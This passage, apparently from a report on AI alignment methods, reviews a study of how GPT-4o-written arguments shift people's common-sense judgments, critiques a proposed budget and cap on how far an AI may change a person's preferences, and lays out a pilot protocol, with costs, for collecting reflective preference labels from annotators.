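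Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied a much more direct influence. They collected 3,000 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and an argument against it. For "bedroom", the argument in favor was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against was that people often share them. Each rater saw one or both arguments.

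Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points on social questions and 0.76 on general ones. Arguments in favour had almost no effect on average, because they raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points on the two kinds of question. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, people start to wonder whether it is obvious.

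The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of raters could have affected these changes. Comparing the new ratings with each other avoids this problem. People rated answers to social questions about a point higher, and answers to general questions three-quarters of a point higher, when they saw an argument for the answer than when they saw one against it.

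Palta and colleagues show that a language model can sway people's judgments even on everyday matters where they need no expert help, but it is unclear how far this carries over to preferences. Preferences might be easier to sway, because there is no right answer to rely on, or harder, because someone deciding whether she likes a film can consult her own reaction. The researchers measured ratings only while the arguments were on the screen, so the effect might not have lasted. The arguments also openly supported one side, which may make people warier than a neutral-sounding question would.

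### Limits on how far an AI may change people

If some influence is unavoidable, developers need to decide how much to allow. Kanwal and Tran propose treating a person's preferences as something an AI changes through its actions, rather than as a fixed target. The AI should try to improve her well-being, within five limits:

- It should not set her short-term wants against her goals, identity and values.
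- She should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- It should not add to the factual mistakes behind her preferences.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Only the third limit puts a number on influence. Let Δ*ₜ* be the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. The AI must keep

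Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₜ* ≤ *B* and every Δ*ₜ* ≤ δ,

where *B* is a total budget and δ is a cap.

The graduate from the earlier example gave equal weight to adventure and closeness to her family. If an AI adviser raises her weight on closeness from 0.5 to 0.6 and it stays there for a year, the change uses up 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 of the budget, measured monthly. If another adviser raises it to 0.9 for two months before it returns to 0.5, the change uses up only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With a budget of 1, only the small lasting change exceeds the limit, even though she might accept or turn down a job abroad during the two months of the large one. A cap of 0.3 would rule out the large change. The cap limits how far the weight can move, so it would still allow a jump of 0.3 in a single day, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

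A more basic objection is that a person may approve in hindsight only because the AI changed her. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on the baseline against which influence is measured, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. If the baseline is having no AI, an AI that successfully helps someone give up gambling could exceed the limit. If the baseline is a good human adviser, developers must first decide what good advice looks like, which is much of what the limit was supposed to settle.

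Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits all involve value judgments, which they think developers should make openly. This is a reasonable reply, since a developer who never measures influence has in effect set no limit on it. But until someone specifies all three, we can't use the proposal to judge whether a particular system is acceptable.

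### A protocol for collecting reflective answers

Developers can check for most of these problems in a pilot study, for example when deciding whether annotators should reflect before comparing chatbot responses.

1. Everyone compares the same ten pairs of responses. Besides choosing a response, they can answer "equally good" or "no preference".
2. The developers randomly assign half of the people to reflect for seven minutes, while the rest do something unrelated.
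3. Within the reflecting group, they randomly vary the order of the questions and which considerations the questions mention.
4. Everyone compares the ten pairs again.
5. Three or four weeks later, everyone compares them once more.

| Part of the protocol | Error it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before and after reflection | Treating a preference that reflection created as one the person already had | Twice as many comparisons, and some people will repeat an answer because they remember it |
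| A group that does not reflect | Crediting reflection with changes that come from answering twice | Half of the participants provide no reflective answers |
| Varied order and prompts | Steering by the questions or by the AI that asks them | More participants, and several sets of questions to write |
| A delayed retest | Counting a temporary change as a lasting one | Weeks of waiting, and some people will not come back |
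| A "no preference" option | Mistaking an answer that the form required for a real preference | Fewer usable labels, and an easy way to skip hard comparisons |

People comparing two responses need separate buttons for "equally good" and "no preference." Developers can count "equally good" as half a vote for each response. Counting "no preference" the same way would misrepresent someone who may not have understood the responses or may not care about the topic.

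Developers can use the results of Li and colleagues to estimate how many people a pilot needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between talking to the AI and watching a video (30.1% against 17.4%), they would need about 170 people per group. For a difference as small as that between writing alone and watching a video, they would need about 800 per group. Asking each person about ten pairs should reduce these numbers somewhat. Comparing two versions of the questions takes at least as many people per version, and usually more, because two ways of reflecting probably differ less from each other than either does from not reflecting.

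If each round of comparisons takes five minutes, the protocol takes each person 22 minutes. At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, 350 people would cost about $2,600, compared with about $600 for a single round without reflection. That is affordable for a pilot but expensive for a full dataset with hundreds of thousands of labels. If the two groups change their answers about equally often, developers can skip reflection. If the reflecting group changes more, developers still need to test whether the new answers are better before training on them.

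Simulated participants are not yet a substitute for real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes AI agents based on the survey records of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.
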